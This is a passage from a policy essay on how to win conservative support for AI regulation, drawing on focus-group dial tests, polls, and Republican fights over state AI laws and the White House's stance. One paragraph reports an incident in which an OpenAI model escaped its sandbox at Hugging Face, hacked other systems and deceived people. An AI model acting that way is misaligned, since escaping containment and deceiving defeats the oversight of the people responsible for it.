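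The usual remedy for present harms is liability. A family whose child was harmed by a chatbot can sue the company, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to be careful. This deterrent fails for very large harms. Suppose AI helped someone release a virus that killed 100 million people, fewer than Steinhauser feared, and a court valued each life at $10 million. The damages would be $1,000 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of one percent of them. The company would therefore have little more reason to prevent this disaster than one a thousandth as large. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages.

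Accountability for catastrophe has to begin before the harm, just as the law requires drivers to get a license and buy insurance before they use the road. For AI, this could mean outside audits, compulsory insurance or tests that a company must pass before releasing a model. Insurers would also have a financial reason to find out how large the risk is, which would help people who disagree about it.

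Conservatives who oppose such rules can reply that the rule of law means punishing people for what they have done under clear laws written in advance. They can add that requiring AI to be "safe", when nobody can define the term, would leave companies at the mercy of officials and trial lawyers. This objection is good against vague rules but weaker against a rule that specifies the test and the passing score. Critics may also argue that fifty different sets of state rules would cripple small companies, and that one national law would be fairer. An advocate can agree as long as the national law contains real requirements and doesn't merely cancel the state ones.

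### The six arguments side by side

| Value | Linking claim | Policy on present harms | Policy on catastrophe | Strongest counter-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and the sacred | Companies are building AI that could replace or rule people | Protection from degrading content | Human control of weapons, and no machines that people can't control | Delay costs the lives of sick people whom AI could help cure |
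| Family and parental authority | AI tutors, companions and workers would displace parents and spouses | Age limits and parental consent | Little, except opposition to AI that could do every job | Parents should choose their children's tools, without officials |
| National loyalty and security | AI could arm enemies or become a threat to the nation itself | Defenses against cyberattacks | Secure laboratories, weapons tests and a verified agreement with China | America must build it before China does |
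| Liberty and distrust of concentrated power | AI would give a few companies or officials unchecked power | Limits on surveillance and censorship | Public disclosure and protection for whistleblowers | Only a world state could stop AI everywhere |
| Prudence and inherited institutions | AI would change institutions quickly and perhaps permanently | Narrow laws that lawmakers revisit often | Delay until developers can show that a system is safe | A worldwide ban would itself be a reckless experiment |
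| Law and accountability | Companies impose risks that they could never pay for | Lawsuits over harm to users | Audits, insurance and tests before release | The law should punish proven harm and avoid vague rules |

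## How conservatives have responded to warnings about AI

Speakers such as Miller and Steinhauser have put versions of the six arguments to conservative audiences, but there is little evidence of how those audiences reacted. The most detailed comes from Engagious, a research firm that ran two rounds of dial tests in the summer of 2026. In a dial test, members of a focus group listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear. Engagious tested its scripts about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

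### What moved conservatives in the dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the script planned for the first round of tests, on July 28 and 29. It would start with problems people already worried about, use the credibility gained to introduce the risk of catastrophe, and then ask for regulation. To make catastrophe believable, the script mentioned that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of it while running companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

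For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious dropped the three executives and told participants about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped seeing warnings of future dangers as fearmongering.

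The script that worked with all four groups had this order:

1. Problems people see now, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future dangers, including people who use AI to cause catastrophic harm or to control others, and AI that threatens people by itself.
4. Specific rules.

Under the six rules, the Energy Department would test AI systems, and companies would need to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" to turn off an AI in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centers. Participants in the first round had supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

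Conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation after hearing about the dangers of AI. They preferred the specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation" because they mistrust bureaucracy. They also worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

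Engagious also tested a script arguing the other side, with promises about health, food and the economy. Participants doubted many of the promises and did not accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious considered the script's arguments weak, and an industry campaign would presumably choose better ones.

This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious does not say how many people took part. Focus groups often have around ten members, so each round may have included only about twenty conservatives. The memo gives no dial scores, so readers can't judge how big the "sizable" effect was. Engagious had no control group and did not randomly assign people to the July or August script. Between rounds, it added the incident, admitted in the script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is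 dehumanizing. Any of these changes, or a more receptive set of people, could have helped.

### Which part of the argument failed

A conservative who is unmoved by a warning about AI may not hold the value it appeals to, or may hold it but doubt that AI threatens it. The second explanation seems to fit the conservatives in the dial tests. They already supported all six rules in July but did not accept that catastrophe was a real possibility, and the main change in August was better evidence that it was. The new script was not written for conservatives in particular. The line that came closest to appealing to a binding value was the one about dehumanization, and it scored a little better with liberals.

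If this reading is right, patriotic wording would have done little to help the July script. In terms of the four questions, the advocate's problem was the linking claim, and she should collect documented incidents before working on the wording.

Conservatives may have been unmoved because the warnings came from AI executives. A chief executive who says his product could end the world also tells investors how powerful it is. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, calling such talk "part fundraising" and partly self-justification. Paul Keary, head of the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say the warnings reflect genuine concern. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026), many respondents took Musk's warnings about AI seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Party loyalty can't fully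 explain why conservatives in particular were unmoved, because Musk had worked for Trump's administration.

Conservative values may also influence which remedies conservatives support more than how alarmed they are about AI. They came to accept that AI could be dangerous but still disliked "more regulation", which suggests that an appeal to limited government could help an advocate defend one rule over another.

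A randomized experiment could separate these explanations. A limited search found none from 2025 or 2026 that rewords warnings about AI to fit conservative values and reports the results by party, though one may exist. The closest work is a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, which asked voters whether they agreed with quoted statements about AI. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, found that voters agreed much more with calls for careful stewardship, and even with condemnation, than with expansive praise. The most popular positive statement was Altman's prediction of faster scientific progress; 38 percent agreed with it and 18 percent disagreed. The statements came from different people and made different claims, so the results don't isolate the effect of appealing to stewardship.

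A better design would divide conservatives into five groups. Two would get a warning based on national loyalty, one with the Hugging Face story and one without. Two would get a plain warning about harm, again with and without the story, and the fifth would get nothing. Detecting an effect of 5 points on a 100-point scale would take about 565 conservatives per group, or roughly 2,800 in all, under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size formula.

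### Whether to open with extinction

For tactical reasons, Miller spent most of his talk on subjects other than extinction. Critics of extinction warnings, by contrast, think that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, people remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The participants lived in the United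 States and the United Kingdom, and the present harms included job losses and systematic bias in AI decisions (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

This is good evidence that one kind of fear does not crowd out the other in a reader's mind, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A congressional committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so using them for superintelligence leaves fewer for chatbots and children.

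The experiments also measured people's concern, not whether they would act on it, for example by calling their senators. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab published a British trial that measured willingness to act among 3,467 adults who had read about different AI harms. Extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100. Politicians may respond differently from the public. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Neither result comes from American conservatives.

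The dial tests suggest that starting with present harms isn't enough. The July script also started with them, and conservatives still did not believe in the catastrophe at the end. They needed an example in between of an AI that had already escaped human control. Without one, a listener may agree about the chatbots and support age limits, but not support testing the most powerful models.

### What Republicans tell pollsters

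Opinion polls reach far more people than focus groups. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, and published the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March, and almost all the same people again in June and July. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the survey's exact wording, which is shortened in places here.

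| What the pollsters asked | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow, or about right? (AP-NORC, September) | Too fast | 54% | 76% |
| Has the government done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI? (Annenberg, June–July) | Too little | 58% | 80% |
| What will AI's impact on the US be over the next 10 years? (Annenberg, June–July) | Negative | 36% | 41% |
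| What impact will it have on children's safety online? (Annenberg, June–July) | Negative | 57% | 66% |
| What impact will it have on employment and jobs? (Annenberg, June–July) | Negative | 50% | 66% |
| Would you oppose or support new data centers in your area? (Annenberg, June–July) | Oppose | 54% | 69% |
| Should the federal government or state governments take the lead on regulating AI? (Annenberg, February–March) | Federal | 47% | 57% |

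Only 9 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too much. Most Republican voters already want some regulation of AI, though the share is smaller than among Democrats. Advocates of regulation therefore don't face an audience of opponents, as advocates of same-sex marriage did in 2004.

Republican opinion may also be moving. The share who said "too little" rose from 53 percent in the winter to 58 percent in the summer, but that could be due to chance, since Annenberg interviewed only about 500 Republicans each time. Their opposition to local data centers rose from 39 to 54 percent, which is too large a rise to be due to chance.

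None of Annenberg's questions concerned catastrophe. The closest item in either poll is AP-NORC's question about priorities. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people agree more readily when a question mentions no tradeoffs. The parties differed on goals that may conflict with caution. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to highly prioritize growing the economy and competing with countries like China.

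The AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation, calls partisan differences "negligible" in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which is based on a June poll. The report also says that support for oversight holds up across several ways of asking. Annenberg, by contrast, found a gap of 22 points that summer. Differences in the questions may explain much of the disagreement. The institute mostly made people choose between specific options, each paired with the strongest objection to it, while Annenberg asked about "regulation" in general, a word that put off conservatives in the dial tests. The institute's wording could also have raised support. In the toplines published with the report (AI Policy Institute, 2026), its question on government testing described the tests as looking for help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks", so people heard part of the case for testing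 before they answered.

Wording can also make a survey answer hard to interpret. Forty percent of Republicans told Annenberg in the winter that AI would have a negative impact on "U.S. competition with China", and 4 percent expected a positive one. Some may have meant that China would win, and others that the rivalry would become more hostile. Neither view gives much support to Republican politicians who cite China as a reason to develop AI quickly, but neither clearly implies support for slowing down.

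Only 15 percent of Republicans wanted states to lead on regulating AI, and 37 percent were not sure who should, even though Republicans in Congress and the states had by then fought over state AI laws for most of a year.

### The 2025 fight over state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of the budget package Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Opposition to the ban grew only after the vote. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports the reasons Republicans and their allies gave for opposing it.

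- **Children.** Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass laws to protect children from AI, and the provision would have undone them. Her legislature would not meet again for two years. She wanted regulation to stay light but said, "we don't beta-test on our kids."
- **The powers of the states.** Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They praised Trump's vision of American AI dominance and objected only to losing their power to protect their citizens. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia called the provision a violation of state rights. She said she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was in it.
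- **Distrust of technology companies.** Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that "tech bros" could not go without regulations for a decade.
- **Religion.** Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to create something greater than the human mind one of the most blasphemous endeavors imaginable. Steinhauser thought that "man's place in the cosmos" was the crux of the matter on the right.

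In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled against the provision. Ted Cruz of Texas, who backed it, worked out a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and added some exemptions. The deal failed after Bannon and others angrily called Blackburn's office. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

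The lopsided count exaggerates how much senators agreed. Mark Beall, who lobbies on AI policy, told Woolf that everyone had realized the votes for the ban weren't there, and after that a senator had little reason to keep supporting it. The coalition's task was also easy because its members only had to block the ban. Paxton wanted to protect a law about children and Greene her state, and neither had to say which AI laws a state should pass.

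Little of this was about catastrophe. Even religious concern did not always lead to caution about speed, and the Christian ministers who had written to the White House that May said they wanted the AI revolution to keep accelerating, but responsibly. The 2025 vote therefore shows that values such as parental authority and distrust of concentrated power can unite Republicans against the technology industry, but not that they would vote for rules to prevent people from losing control of AI.

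### The White House against its own allies

In December 2025, Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws. His executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked in sales at Google, wrote a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have given employees who disclosed problems a right to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according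 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary, 69.5 to 30.5 percent. The White House's opposition to his bill evidently didn't stop him from winning, though the result doesn't show that voters wanted AI regulation, since they had other reasons to choose between the two men.

In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, Steinhauser and the activist Amy Kremer, asked him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that this put them at odds with the prevailing White House view that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light. They said they worried that "unelected elites" could gain undue control over AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*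 (2026). This is the argument from concentrated power, but their remedy gives more power to the president, which suits people who trust the current one.

On September 14, after new warnings from the industry, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China (Boudreaux, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*, 2026). The table compares his position with those of three other Republicans, using Boudreaux (2026) and *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026).

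| Republican | What he wanted in September 2026 | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | No new restrictions from Congress | The government has enough power already, and opposition to AI helps China |
| Mike Johnson, House speaker | Companies that police themselves, and no moratorium | The US would lose its edge to China, and legislatures reach for red tape |
| Senator Thom Tillis | Rules that start with the industry, some of which Congress could write into law | Companies need consequences for those that break the rules |
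| Senator Josh Hawley | An Energy Department program to test for dangers, including loss of control | The administration tests informally, and a law would make sure it continues |

Johnson disputed the danger most directly, saying the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He and Trump both cited China, which is the strongest way to use the argument from national loyalty against the warnings. Hawley's proposal is close to one of the rules that conservatives supported in the dial tests. So is a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

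Johnson's tone changed within two days. On Sunday night, before Trump's post, he wrote that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails", as long as they preserved innovation and the lead over China. On Tuesday he told reporters that the companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Experiments on party cues give reason to expect such a change after the president mocked the word. But Johnson could want guardrails and still oppose a forced slowdown.

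Tillis, who was retiring, rejected Trump's description of the issue as a hoax. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, another Republican who urged caution, was also about to leave Congress. Neither had to worry about a primary challenger with Trump's endorsement. Hawley, who was staying, supported testing without attacking the president and gave the administration credit for what it was already doing. That is probably the easier way for a Republican who wants to keep his seat to disagree with Trump.

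### The voluntary accord

Two weeks after the post, on September 29, Trump announced that he and leaders of AI companies had signed an accord of voluntary commitments. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) says the accord will include internal and external reviews. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) adds that independent auditors will check whether AI systems operate as intended. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows.

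The accord accepts part of what the people warning about AI had asked for, since outside audits make sense only if companies' own assurances are not enough. It also fits the conservative preference for letting an industry govern itself. A company that fails an audit, or stops taking part, breaks no law. Democrats had already criticized earlier pledges for not being binding, and Boudreaux quotes Senator Mark Warner of Virginia saying that voluntary pledges did not "meet this moment".

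In the AP-NORC poll, which ended the day before the accord, only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. When asked which party they trusted more on AI, 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither. An advocate appealing to conservatives therefore faces a party whose leader has taken a side but whose voters have not clearly followed him.

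### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Trump did not change course, posting afterward that he was completely behind "super intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it, according to the Czech newspaper Lidovky.cz (*Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*).

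Some congressional Republicans kept working on AI safety. Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, alongside two Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte of California had written the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would make the largest developers publish plans that cover catastrophic risk and, for three years, stop states from imposing some duties of their own. In November Trahan began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

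Republicans broke with the administration more readily over chips. In December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell an advanced chip to approved Chinese customers. After a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Johnson joined the Democratic leader in supporting chip restrictions in the annual defense bill. Conservatives in the dial tests also worried about China. Restricting chip sales is easy to support on national security grounds, and the burden falls mainly on China and the companies that sell to it. Republicans have been slower to cite national security as a reason to restrict what American companies build at home.

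State Republicans have continued too. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in 2027. At a panel in Washington on December 1, he called the states "laboratories of democracy" and said Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep control of matters such as children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

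Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to pass AI regulation, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. The conservative commentator Bill O'Reilly said on television that he would be surprised if Trump vetoed AI regulation. If Trump did, Congress could override him with 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.
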